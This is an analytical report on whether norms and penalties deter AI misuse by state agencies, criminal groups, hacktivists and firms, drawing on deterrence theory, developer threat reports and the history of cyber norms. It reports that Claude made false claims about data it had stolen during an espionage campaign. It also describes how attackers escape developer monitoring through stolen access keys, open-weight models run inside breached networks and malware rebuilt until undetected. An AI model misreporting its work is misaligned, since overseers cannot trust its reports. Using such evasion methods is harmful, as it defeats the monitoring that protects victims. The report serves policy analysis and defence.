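# Which AI misuse actors are deterred by norms and penalties, and which are not

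## What does it take for a norm or a penalty to deter someone?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, by a person or organisation, to cause harm or break a law or rule. Known cases include fraud, blackmail, non-consensual intimate images and help with cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts the manipulation of opinion as malicious use, along with the risk that AI might help a novice develop a biological weapon. Governments, courts and AI developers respond to misuse with criminal charges, sanctions, account bans, public accusations and agreed standards of conduct. The same response can deter one offender but not another, mostly because they want different things and have different things to lose.

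*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse, where a user intends harm, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. It also distinguishes mistakes, which nobody intended, and "structural" harms, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. Deterrence applies most directly to misuse, because there a person weighs whether to act. The paper counts only harm that the developer did not want, so its definition excludes a firm that breaks the law with its own model. A comparison of offenders has to include such firms, so it needs a wider definition.

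One of the four kinds of actor that misuse AI is a state agency, meaning an intelligence, military or security body, or a contractor working on its orders. State agencies seek secrets, military advantage or political effect abroad. Their governments can lose trade, allies and diplomatic standing, but the agencies' officers are usually safe from foreign police while they stay at home.

A criminal group is a set of people who cooperate to break the law for money. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, treats the professional criminal as someone choosing an occupation, who compares the returns from crime with those from honest work and counts arrest among the risks of the job. Professional criminals can lose their takings, and they can lose their freedom where police are able and willing to arrest them.

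An ideological individual acts alone or nearly alone for a political, religious or personal cause. These individuals include hacktivists, who disrupt computer systems to make a political point. They often have a lot to lose and live where the police can arrest them, but they may think the cause is worth the loss.

Firms want profit and market position. They have registered addresses, bank accounts, licences and named directors, which makes them the easiest of the four to find and fine, but a firm can decide that a fine is worth paying.

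### Four ways to discourage an act

Much of deterrence theory developed around nuclear weapons, where deterrence relied almost entirely on the threat of retaliation. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, thought this history had left analysts with too narrow a view. His *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) defines deterrence as dissuading people by making them believe they will lose more from an act than they can expect to gain. It describes four mechanisms that can produce this belief: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms.

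Punishment deters by threatening a penalty after the offence. The penalty need not be of the same kind as the offence. Martin Libicki, an analyst Nye draws on, ranked the possible replies to a cyberattack from diplomatic protest through economic measures and counter-hacking to physical and finally nuclear force. All of them depend on attribution, which means working out who carried out the act and on whose behalf. The target must also believe that the other side can and will carry out its threat, and must know which acts would trigger it, as Siebens and Pytlak (2025) point out in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

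Experts disagree about how plainly to draw that line. Siebens and Pytlak want governments to state their limits clearly. Nye worried that too precise a list of responses invites an opponent to try tactics just short of what would trigger the next one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in US policy. It tries to combine the two approaches by proposing a detailed, largely classified plan for responding to, for example, a foreign state's theft of an American AI model, along with a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

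Denial works beforehand by making an act likely to fail or too laborious to be worthwhile. It doesn't require knowing who the attacker is. Identity checks on an AI service's customers are a simple example. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they discourage malicious users, who have to get past the check to gain access and again to regain it.

Blocking an attack, however, does not necessarily discourage the attacker. Siebens and Pytlak note that Microsoft reportedly blocks 600 million attacks every day, and conclude that better defences have not reduced malicious activity at its source. Someone who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails has little reason to give up. Nye expected denial to work on criminals and small states, but thought that a major intelligence agency would penetrate most defences with time and effort.

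Entanglement means that the attacker would share in the damage. Nye recounts that in 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell some of China's huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that the sale would impose large costs on China too, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea has few ties to the world economy, so it would share little of the damage.

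A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave, whether or not it is law. Nye's main example is the taboo on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the US military regarded small nuclear weapons as more or less normal equipment, and in 1954 and 1955 its most senior officer told President Eisenhower that defending positions in Vietnam and near Taiwan would require them. Eisenhower rejected the advice. Because nuclear weapons have now gone unused for another seventy years, any leader would expect worse consequences for using them. The taboo on chemical weapons, however, did not stop Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad from using them against their own citizens.

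Some theorists object that only punishment, or at most punishment and denial, counts as deterrence. Nye considered this mainly a semantic question, and it is when comparing offenders. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a criminal gives up on robbing a bank because its defences are too good or because he fears prison. The distinction matters when choosing a measure, because each mechanism requires something different of whoever uses it.

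### Conscience and reputation

Norms discourage people through conscience and through fear of losing others' respect, and the two need different conditions. Glenn Snyder, a theorist of the nuclear period whom Nye quotes, wrote in 1961 that an aggressor might hold back out of conscience or, more likely, for fear of losing moral standing with other countries. Criminologists make the same division for ordinary offenders. *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice* (Grasmick and Bursik, 1990) adds two deterrents to the fines and prison terms that the state imposes. These are embarrassment, which is the loss of respect from people whose opinion the offender values, and shame, which offenders impose on themselves.

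*Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions* (Tibbetts, 1997) offers some evidence that expecting to feel ashamed can deter people. University students read scenarios and said what they would do. Those who expected to feel ashamed even if nobody found out were less inclined to shoplift or drive drunk. Students were also less inclined to shoplift if they expected to feel ashamed when found out.

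These feelings can change within a few years. *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law* (Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey, 1991) compared surveys of Oklahoma City residents from before and after an anti-littering campaign. The share who strongly agreed that they would feel guilty if they littered rose from 37% in 1982 to 67% in 1989. The share who were sure they would lose other people's respect rose from 8% to 21%, and the share who thought they would probably litter fell from 39% to 31%. Attitudes may have changed for other reasons over those seven years, and what people tell an interviewer about litter is weak evidence of what a hacker or a ministry would do. The studies do make it plausible that breaking a norm brings a penalty of its own, separate from the legal one, and that a campaign can increase it.

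A norm can restrain an organisation through the consciences of its members and of the lawyers who review its plans. According to former officials cited by Nye, the laws of armed conflict and doubts about assessing the damage may have kept the United States from using cyberweapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011. If so, the restraint did not depend on a foreign government finding out or complaining.

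Actors can also hold back for reasons unrelated to disapproval. In an article that Wladawsky-Berger (2022) summarises, Nye gave coordination, prudence, damage to reputation and peer pressure as the reasons states accept norms. Coordination and prudence are forms of self-interest, so a state that follows a norm for those reasons may drop it when its interests change.

### A rule for the decision

The four mechanisms fit into a single comparison. Its starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay that founded the economic study of crime. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, have much the same motives as everyone else and face different costs and benefits. Add a term for norms, and an actor goes ahead if

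q × B > C + p × S + N

Here B is the gain if the act succeeds, and q is the chance that it does. C is the cost of carrying it out, p is the chance that someone both identifies and reaches the actor, S is the penalty that follows, and N is the cost of breaking the norm. Multiplying p by S is the standard first approximation. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters as much as a certain loss of $100.

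The table below uses invented figures to show how the parts interact. In every row, the gain B is 100 and the penalty S is 1,000.

| Invented case | Expected gain (q × B) | Cost (C) | Expected penalty (p × S) | Norm cost (N) | Worth of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, p = 10% | 50 | 10 | 100 | 0 | −60 |
| q = 0.5, p = 1% | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +30 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
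| p = 1%, with a norm cost of 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | −20 |
| p = 1%, with defences that cut q to 0.15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| p = 1%, with entanglement that adds 35 to C | 50 | 45 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

With the same penalty, the actor expects to lose from the act if the chance of identification and arrest is 10%, and to gain if it is 1%. The break-even chance is 4%. A legislature that could not raise the chance above 1% would need a penalty above 4,000 to make the expected result negative. If the chance is zero, no penalty makes a difference, which is close to the position of a hacker whose own government will never hand him over. The other rows show that a norm, a good defence or a shared loss can each make the expected result negative even when the chance of arrest is 1%.

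The chance p is the chance that investigators identify an offender multiplied by the chance that police can arrest an offender who has been identified. If investigators identify half of all offenders and police can arrest one in fifty of those, p is 1%. Identifying every offender would raise it only to 2%. Public naming requires only identification, so the reputational part of N can deter offenders even when the threat of prison does not.

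The part of N that comes from fear of other people's reaction depends on exposure, while conscience does not. Suppose that 40 of the 50 points of norm cost in the table are fear of other people's reaction and 10 are conscience, and that the actor sees a 10% chance of exposure. The effective norm cost is then 14, and the act is worth +16 again. The split also resolves an apparent inconsistency in Nye, who says in one place that attribution is not a large factor for norms and in another that norms need some degree of it, because only the reputational part requires attribution.

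Several things about real decisions do not appear in the arithmetic:

- All the quantities are the actor's own beliefs. Nye stressed that deterrence is a psychological process, and that parts of one organisation may see the same risk differently. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry are his example.
- The rule treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Becker showed that people with a taste for risk respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, and the reverse holds for people who dislike risk.
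- It compares the act with doing nothing. Becker's offender compares it with the next best use of the same resources, which may be another offence.
- A penalty that is already at its maximum gives no reason to choose the lesser crime. Stigler's thief, who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars, might as well take 5,000.

The most serious objection is that people may not reason this way. Siebens and Pytlak acknowledge that deterrence by punishment and by denial both assume a basically rational actor who weighs costs against benefits. The rule still works reasonably well for people with strange goals, since someone who values a cause above life has an enormous benefit, B. Nye accepted that truly suicidal actors are always hard to deter. The rule works poorly for people who act on impulse or never think about the penalty.

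In *Deterrence and Norms to Foster Stability in Cyberspace*, Taddeo (2018) argues that threats will not work at first in cyberspace because attacks succeed too often (q is high) and attribution is too uncertain (p is low). Taddeo proposes striking back at the attacking computer system, which a defender can find without knowing who operates it, to discourage further attacks. This raises C but risks harming a third party whose machine the attacker is using.

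### Why success is hard to see

Successful deterrence is hard to confirm because when it works, nothing happens. Nye mentions reports that Russia and China had planted malicious software in American electricity networks, notes that no large attack had followed, and asks whether this means deterrence had worked. It might have, but the two governments might equally have feared the economic damage to themselves, or never have meant to use the software outside a war. To settle the question, we would need to work out what they would have done without deterrence, and the evidence for that is usually secret.

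Even a visible change in behavior after a clear warning can have several explanations. In the autumn of 2016 the Obama administration warned Russia about interfering in the presidential election, eventually using a hotline for cyber incidents. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a deterrence success. Critics replied that the Russians had already got most of what they wanted.

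Counts of AI misuse incidents are also poor. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence of AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong and describes incident numbers as rising rapidly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical review, which counted 149 harmful incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It considers such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and are legally required to report them only above high thresholds.

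It is doubtful that the totals show a trend. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, does not measure volume because curators decide which cases to include. FBI complaint figures leave out victims who don't report, and in earlier years they did not separate fraud with cloned voices from other business email fraud. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited. It is reasonably certain that misuse is happening and probable that it is growing, but the totals don't show how much of it any particular penalty has prevented. If a penalty halved the rate of offending while cheap tools doubled the number of potential offenders, the total would stay the same.

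A fall in the numbers is no easier to interpret, because the actor may have stopped, shifted to another target, tool, place or method, or hidden its activity. Criminologists call the second response displacement. Becker cites evidence that offenders substitute one offence for another, and Nye expected good defences to divert some attackers to other means. Nye also remarks that sophisticated states conceal their intrusions more effectively when they wish to, so a year with few detected intrusions may reflect better concealment.

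When an AI developer bans accounts for fraud and then finds fewer fraudulent accounts, the fraudsters may have stopped committing fraud. They may also have learned to make their requests look innocent, or moved to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The developer's own records would look the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as victims' complaints, activity on rival services or testimony from former fraudsters.

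## Who misuses AI, and can they be identified?

The misuse cases that AI developers have published since 2025 involve all four kinds of actor: state agencies, criminal groups, individuals with a cause, and firms. Most penalties depend on identifying who was responsible. Investigators can often show that the same people carried out a series of attacks, but it is much harder to learn who those people are or who they work for.

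### Three steps of attribution

Attribution takes three steps. Investigators first use technical traces, such as shared servers, similar code and regular working hours, to show that the same people were behind several incidents. They then try to name those people. Finally, they try to establish who those people were working for, which could be a government, a paying client, a gang or only themselves. Evidence for this last step often comes from contracts, payments or spies, because a hacked computer rarely holds it.

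Identifying the people responsible can take years. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms in August 2026. Chinese contractors had built the platforms without AI. They worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security, and they had been operating since May 2018.

Investigators do not have to complete the steps in order. A government may be confident that a foreign intelligence service ran an operation without knowing any officer's name, and police may arrest a hacker without finding out who paid him.

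How much developers and governments need to know about a misuser depends on the response. A ban requires the least, because the developer only has to find that an account broke its rules. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, banned an account that was drafting documents for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon, although it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation. To impose sanctions, the US Treasury's sanctions office must name a person or organisation and have reason to believe that they meet the criteria in the sanctions order, but it can rely on classified information. A conviction requires a named defendant, admissible evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the offence.

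There is no fixed standard of proof for publicly accusing a foreign government. The accuser has to persuade its allies, and may have to do so without revealing its sources. It needs good evidence of who was behind the operation, but not the names of individual operators.

The chance of identification in the decision rule therefore differs by penalty. A hacker might face a high chance of losing an account, a modest chance of appearing on a sanctions list and almost no chance of a trial.

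### What developers have documented

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing its extent, and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

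Some outside researchers questioned how effective the campaign had been because Claude had made false claims about the data and credentials it had taken, according to an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Anthropic had reported this weakness itself. Others argued that the group's open-source tools should be fairly easy to detect. But according to an article on Lawfare, a national security site, the innovation lay in the framework that directed the tools.

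The larger gap in identifying the group is that Anthropic blamed the Chinese state without publishing its evidence. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which fits a state agency, but it has since argued that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most account holders were still preparing for attacks. The most common use was malware development (560 accounts), and only 54 accounts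 used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so a change in what investigators recorded could also affect the figures. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The study gives little information about who the account holders were, because the researchers anonymised the accounts and compared them by risk, not by type of actor.

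Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one). The actors included suspected spies, extortionists from the ShinyHunters network, a French-speaking hacktivist, spyware vendors, and a consultant who built a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service.

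Anthropic could establish more about the people involved in some cases than in others, and it gave a confidence level for some of its conclusions. The table shows six of the less prominent cases.

| Operation | The operators | On whose behalf they acted |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news websites for readers on six continents | A French advertising agency | Probably paying clients, whom Anthropic could not identify |
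| Attempts to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria | Someone working in Chinese | Chinese state security, through a contractor (low confidence) |
| Influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One account holder | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) |
| Surveillance software for use against Iranians | Two linked units with 16 accounts | Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
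| Software for an autonomous drone swarm | A small freelance team in Russia | Unclear; the team claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify |
| Batches of posts praising a Kenyan minister | One unidentified person | Plausibly the ruling coalition, but no specific organisation |

Identifying the advertising agency may not establish who was responsible. The agency ran sites that took different political sides in different countries. Anthropic found signs that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but no evidence that any government had directed the work. The agency, which has an address in France, could be penalized, but its customers could still hire another one.

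Google's investigators have a wider view because they also respond to break-ins. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on that work and on the use of Google's own Gemini models. In November the group reported what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without a person. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data on the attackers' server suggested they were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

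Russian comments in code are weak evidence of who is behind an attack. They suggest that someone who worked on the code knew Russian, but Russian speakers live in many countries, and a careful attacker could plant the comments to mislead investigators. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google also found criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with the same open-source attack tools. These tools currently work fast and leave conspicuous traces, which helps defenders notice an attack but helps less in identifying the attacker, because anyone can download the tools and leave similar traces.

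### What company reports leave out

Company threat reports count only the people the company caught. Anthropic's figures, for example, omit anyone who evaded its detection or used another developer's model. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and describes those in the September report as notable and novel, not typical. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

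It is therefore impossible to calculate how likely a misuser is to be identified. Suppose a developer attributes nine of the ten cases it publishes. If 900 other people misused its models in the same period and it identified none of them, the true identification rate would be about 1%. The published cases probably also overrepresent careless operators, because investigators can say the most about people who gave themselves away.

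Only one of the September cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. The reason may be the safeguards on Mythos, which Anthropic says greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But the record would look the same if the most capable attackers had used those models without being noticed.

Companies also have their own interests in what they report. Some of the firms that Anthropic accuses of distillation are its competitors, and a company that publishes evidence of misuse risks headlines blaming its product. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned after the September report that companies would stop sharing such findings unless someone encouraged or required them to. Outside checks help where they exist. Microsoft, for instance, had investigated some of the Russian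 activity in the September report and linked it to the same group.

### Does skill still reveal a state?

For decades, investigators took a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic now argues that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because AI supplies the labour and specialist knowledge that only well-funded teams used to have.

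One was an espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators used AI to monitor whether security products had detected their software and, when they had, to rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Based on the targets and working methods, Anthropic judged the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic also noted that one operator spoke Russian, and published that person's online handle but no real name.

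The other operation also looked like the work of a state. A Chinese-speaking group, probably living in Changsha in Hunan province, targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible "zero-day" flaws (weaknesses unknown to the software's maker) in one month. Two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job.

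Anthropic calls the Changsha operation espionage, and the group collected material on subjects that matter to Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic does not name an agency that ordered the operation, and some evidence suggests that none did. The group also targeted more than a dozen Chinese companies, and the operators focused their own hands-on work on victims inside China. They might have been contractors, freelancers hoping to sell what they found, or students building a reputation.

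In the Russian case, investigators had a probable employer but no real name, while in the Chinese case they knew a good deal about two of the people but had not established whether anyone employed them. The actors' skill did not settle either question, and in Changsha it would have encouraged an investigator to assume too quickly that a state was involved.

An example with invented figures shows how much weaker apparent sophistication can become as evidence of a state operation. Suppose that for every state operation there are four by other actors, and that 80% of state operations look sophisticated but only 4% of the others do. An operation that looks sophisticated then has an 83% chance of being a state's. If AI raises the share of sophisticated-looking operations among the other actors to 40%, and state operations stay the same, that chance falls to 33%.

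Guru and colleagues found that an account holder's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This suggests that people with little skill can now do dangerous things with AI. The study did not compare states with criminals, so it does not directly test whether skill distinguishes them.

Anthropic's claim is probably right about the volume and technical quality of an operation, but it is less certain to hold for the ability to stay hidden. Google found that today's automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, so a quiet operation that lasts for years may still point to an intelligence service. However, Google expects the tools to become stealthier. A group's habits also provide evidence separate from its skill, and they contributed to the link with Midnight Blizzard.

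AI may also make a group's habits harder to recognise. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a finding by the security company Bitdefender that one Chinese espionage group had used AI to expand its malware and had created seven separate families of remote-access tools. Investigators who once recognised a group by its code would have to work out that one group had made all seven. If that becomes normal, they will have to rely more on whom a group targets and what it does with the stolen material. Those clues can also mislead, since a criminal may steal the documents a spy would want in order to sell them.

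### What a developer's logs reveal

An AI developer that runs its own model may see people planning an attack or propaganda campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. Earlier investigators lacked this source of evidence. Victims see an attack when it arrives, and social media companies usually see a propaganda campaign once it is circulating.

People who misuse AI sometimes reveal who they are to the chatbot. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the staff of three Iranian propaganda operations used foreign phone numbers and disguised their locations when they registered. But they then repeatedly named their institutions, locations and jobs in conversation, and produced documents with official footers. Anthropic checked these details against public sources before naming the institutions. In a separate case, a user in a group compiling files on religious leaders disclosed that they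 were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

An AI company's own logs are not always enough to identify who is misusing its models. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a project that tracks the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and it found the Kenyan campaign because OpenAI had shared a tip about a repeat offender. Anthropic also cannot see what happens to an influence operation's content after it leaves the platform, so it depends on other companies and researchers to find out.

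Stolen access keys make it harder to identify who is using an account. An access key is a string of characters that an AI service uses to identify which customer to bill, so someone who uses another customer's key appears in the records under that customer's name. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to running their attacks on keys taken from their victims. Criminal resellers also make users harder to identify by selling access to people who never deal with the developer.

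The developer still receives the requests, so it can recognise an attack by its content, cancel the stolen key and warn the customer. It may also be able to link requests sent with different stolen keys if they describe the same targets or continue the same project. But it loses the registration and payment information that might have identified the attacker.

The developer of an open-weight model usually has no logs of its use. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google found hackers linked to China installing such models on cloud networks they had broken into, which keeps their requests away from commercial services that might monitor them. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations. A company that runs a model for its customers does have logs, but Lee observes that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products.

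Investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. According to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after adopting open models, but the firm could not always identify the model. The Israeli security company Dream had the same difficulty with an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

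Many attackers still use commercial models. The automated system that Google found in November combined leading commercial models with ones running on the attackers' own machines, and a Chinese researcher who used Claude to plan strikes on air defences ran a private model alongside it. The developer of a commercial model can see only the part of such an operation that the operator chooses to run through its service.

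## Do agreed norms restrain state agencies?

Governments agreed on norms for their own hacking in 2015, years before AI systems could do much of the work. Their conduct since then is the best evidence on whether a norm can restrain an intelligence service or an army. The norms cover what an operation does, regardless of the tools used, so they also apply to hacking with AI.

### The eleven norms of 2015

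In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments drew up 11 voluntary norms, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus that December. All UN members accepted them again in 2021. The norms supplement international law and do not change any state's legal obligations.

Three of the norms are prohibitions. States should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, or to stop it serving the public. They should not attack the emergency teams that handle other countries' cyber incidents or knowingly let their territory be used for cyber operations that break international law. The other eight mostly describe good conduct. States should cooperate on security, weigh all the relevant information before blaming another state, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure,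 answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report software flaws responsibly.

None of the 11 UN cyber norms forbids ordinary espionage, so an agency can break into a foreign ministry's network and read its mail without violating them. The norm on critical infrastructure covers only operations that violate international law and intentionally damage infrastructure or impair its service. An agency that enters a power company's network, studies it and leaves everything running can argue that it has complied.

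In 2026 the UN opened the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on information and communications technologies (ICTs) in international security. The forum has no power to investigate or punish breaches of agreed norms. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (UNIDIR, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the forum as open, inclusive and led by states. It reports that the forum held an organisational session in March and its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. Delegations said that AI speeds up attacks and helps attackers with few resources, and they asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI governance. One of the forum's two working groups covers new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other covers helping countries protect theirs.

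### The Obama–Xi pledge

The best test of a cyber norm is the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information for commercial advantage. The United States had long argued that governments may spy for national security but should not steal a company's designs to help its competitors. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, China signed a similar agreement with Britain a month later. In November 2015 the G20 countries, including Russia, accepted the same norm.

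In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published what became the main evidence on whether China had kept its pledge. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China and counted the networks they had compromised. The count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye's figures do not directly measure whether China complied, because FireEye counted break-ins of every kind and the pledge banned theft only for certain purposes. A Chinese group that stole aircraft designs would have broken the pledge if it stole them for a state-owned manufacturer, but not if it stole them for the air force. An outsider who sees only the break-in often cannot tell why the designs were stolen.

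There are at least five explanations for the fall, and they fit the dates unequally.

| Explanation | Start | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusations and the US indictment of five Chinese army officers | 2013 to May 2014 | The indictment came just before the fall began | The officers were safe from arrest in China |
| Threat of sanctions | Mainly the weeks before the September 2015 summit | It targeted anyone who benefited from stolen data | Too late to have started the fall |
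| Xi's anti-corruption campaign and military reform | From about 2013 | It reduced soldiers' freedom to hack for private profit | It does not explain a rise in hacking against Russia |
| Greater stealth | Gradual | FireEye and a senior US official both saw fewer but more focused attacks | It would have to be very large to explain the whole fall |
| The pledge | September 2015 | Break-ins stayed low in the months that followed | Too late to have started the fall |

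Better concealment probably accounts for some of the fall in the number of break-ins FireEye detected, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. If the true number of break-ins had stayed the same, the share FireEye noticed would have had to fall by more than five-sixths in about three years, for example from 60% to under 10%. If the true number had halved, that share would still have had to fall by more than two-thirds.

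Evidence from Russia complicates the explanation based on Chinese reform. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. If Xi's reforms had reduced Chinese hacking overall, attacks on Russia should have fallen too. It looks more like hackers moved from American to Russian targets, as they would under pressure from Washington. However, Kaspersky and FireEye had different customers and methods, so their figures may not be comparable.

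The threat of sanctions may have mattered more than its late start suggests. The indictment named officers who had no need to travel to the United States, but sanctions would also have reached the companies that used the stolen information. A company that sells abroad has a lot to lose if it is cut off from American banks and customers, so the threat could reduce the value of the theft to China even if the hackers themselves had nothing to fear.

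Most likely, Chinese reform and American accusations started the fall, and the threat of sanctions and the pledge helped keep the numbers low. The pledge's separate effect is impossible to measure because Beijing made the promise while Washington was preparing sanctions. Its wording may still have helped by making clear to both bureaucracies which kind of theft would cause trouble.

### What happened after 2017

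The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but it did not hold. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said publicly that China was violating it. A month later the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign in association with the Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies also blamed China.

The charges also cast doubt on the apparent decline in break-ins. Prosecutors alleged that since about 2014, when FireEye's count began to fall, the group had been attacking companies that manage other firms' computer systems. A hacker who breaks into one such company can reach many of its clients, so a count of break-ins would understate the damage.

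The pledge may therefore have worked for two or three years and then lapsed, or the army may have reduced its commercial hacking while the Ministry of State Security continued. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations. If the pledge lapsed, the obvious reason is worsening relations between the two countries, since the United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and China had less goodwill left to protect. If the work moved to the ministry, the pledge restrained only the agency whose officers had been caught.

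The ban on commercial theft is also easy to avoid. The espionage operation that Anthropic linked to public reporting on Russia's Midnight Blizzard group took the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and the operators spent several days working out how the product was built. Russia had accepted the G20 norm against commercial theft of intellectual property, but it is fighting a war in which both sides rely on drones, so it could say that it wanted the technology for its army, not its firms.

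### The infrastructure norm and Volt Typhoon

The first serious breach of the infrastructure norm came on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed it, when hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, is a less clear-cut case and more worrying for the United States. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group began entering the networks of infrastructure organisations in Guam and on the American mainland in mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia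 and New Zealand, published an advisory the same day.

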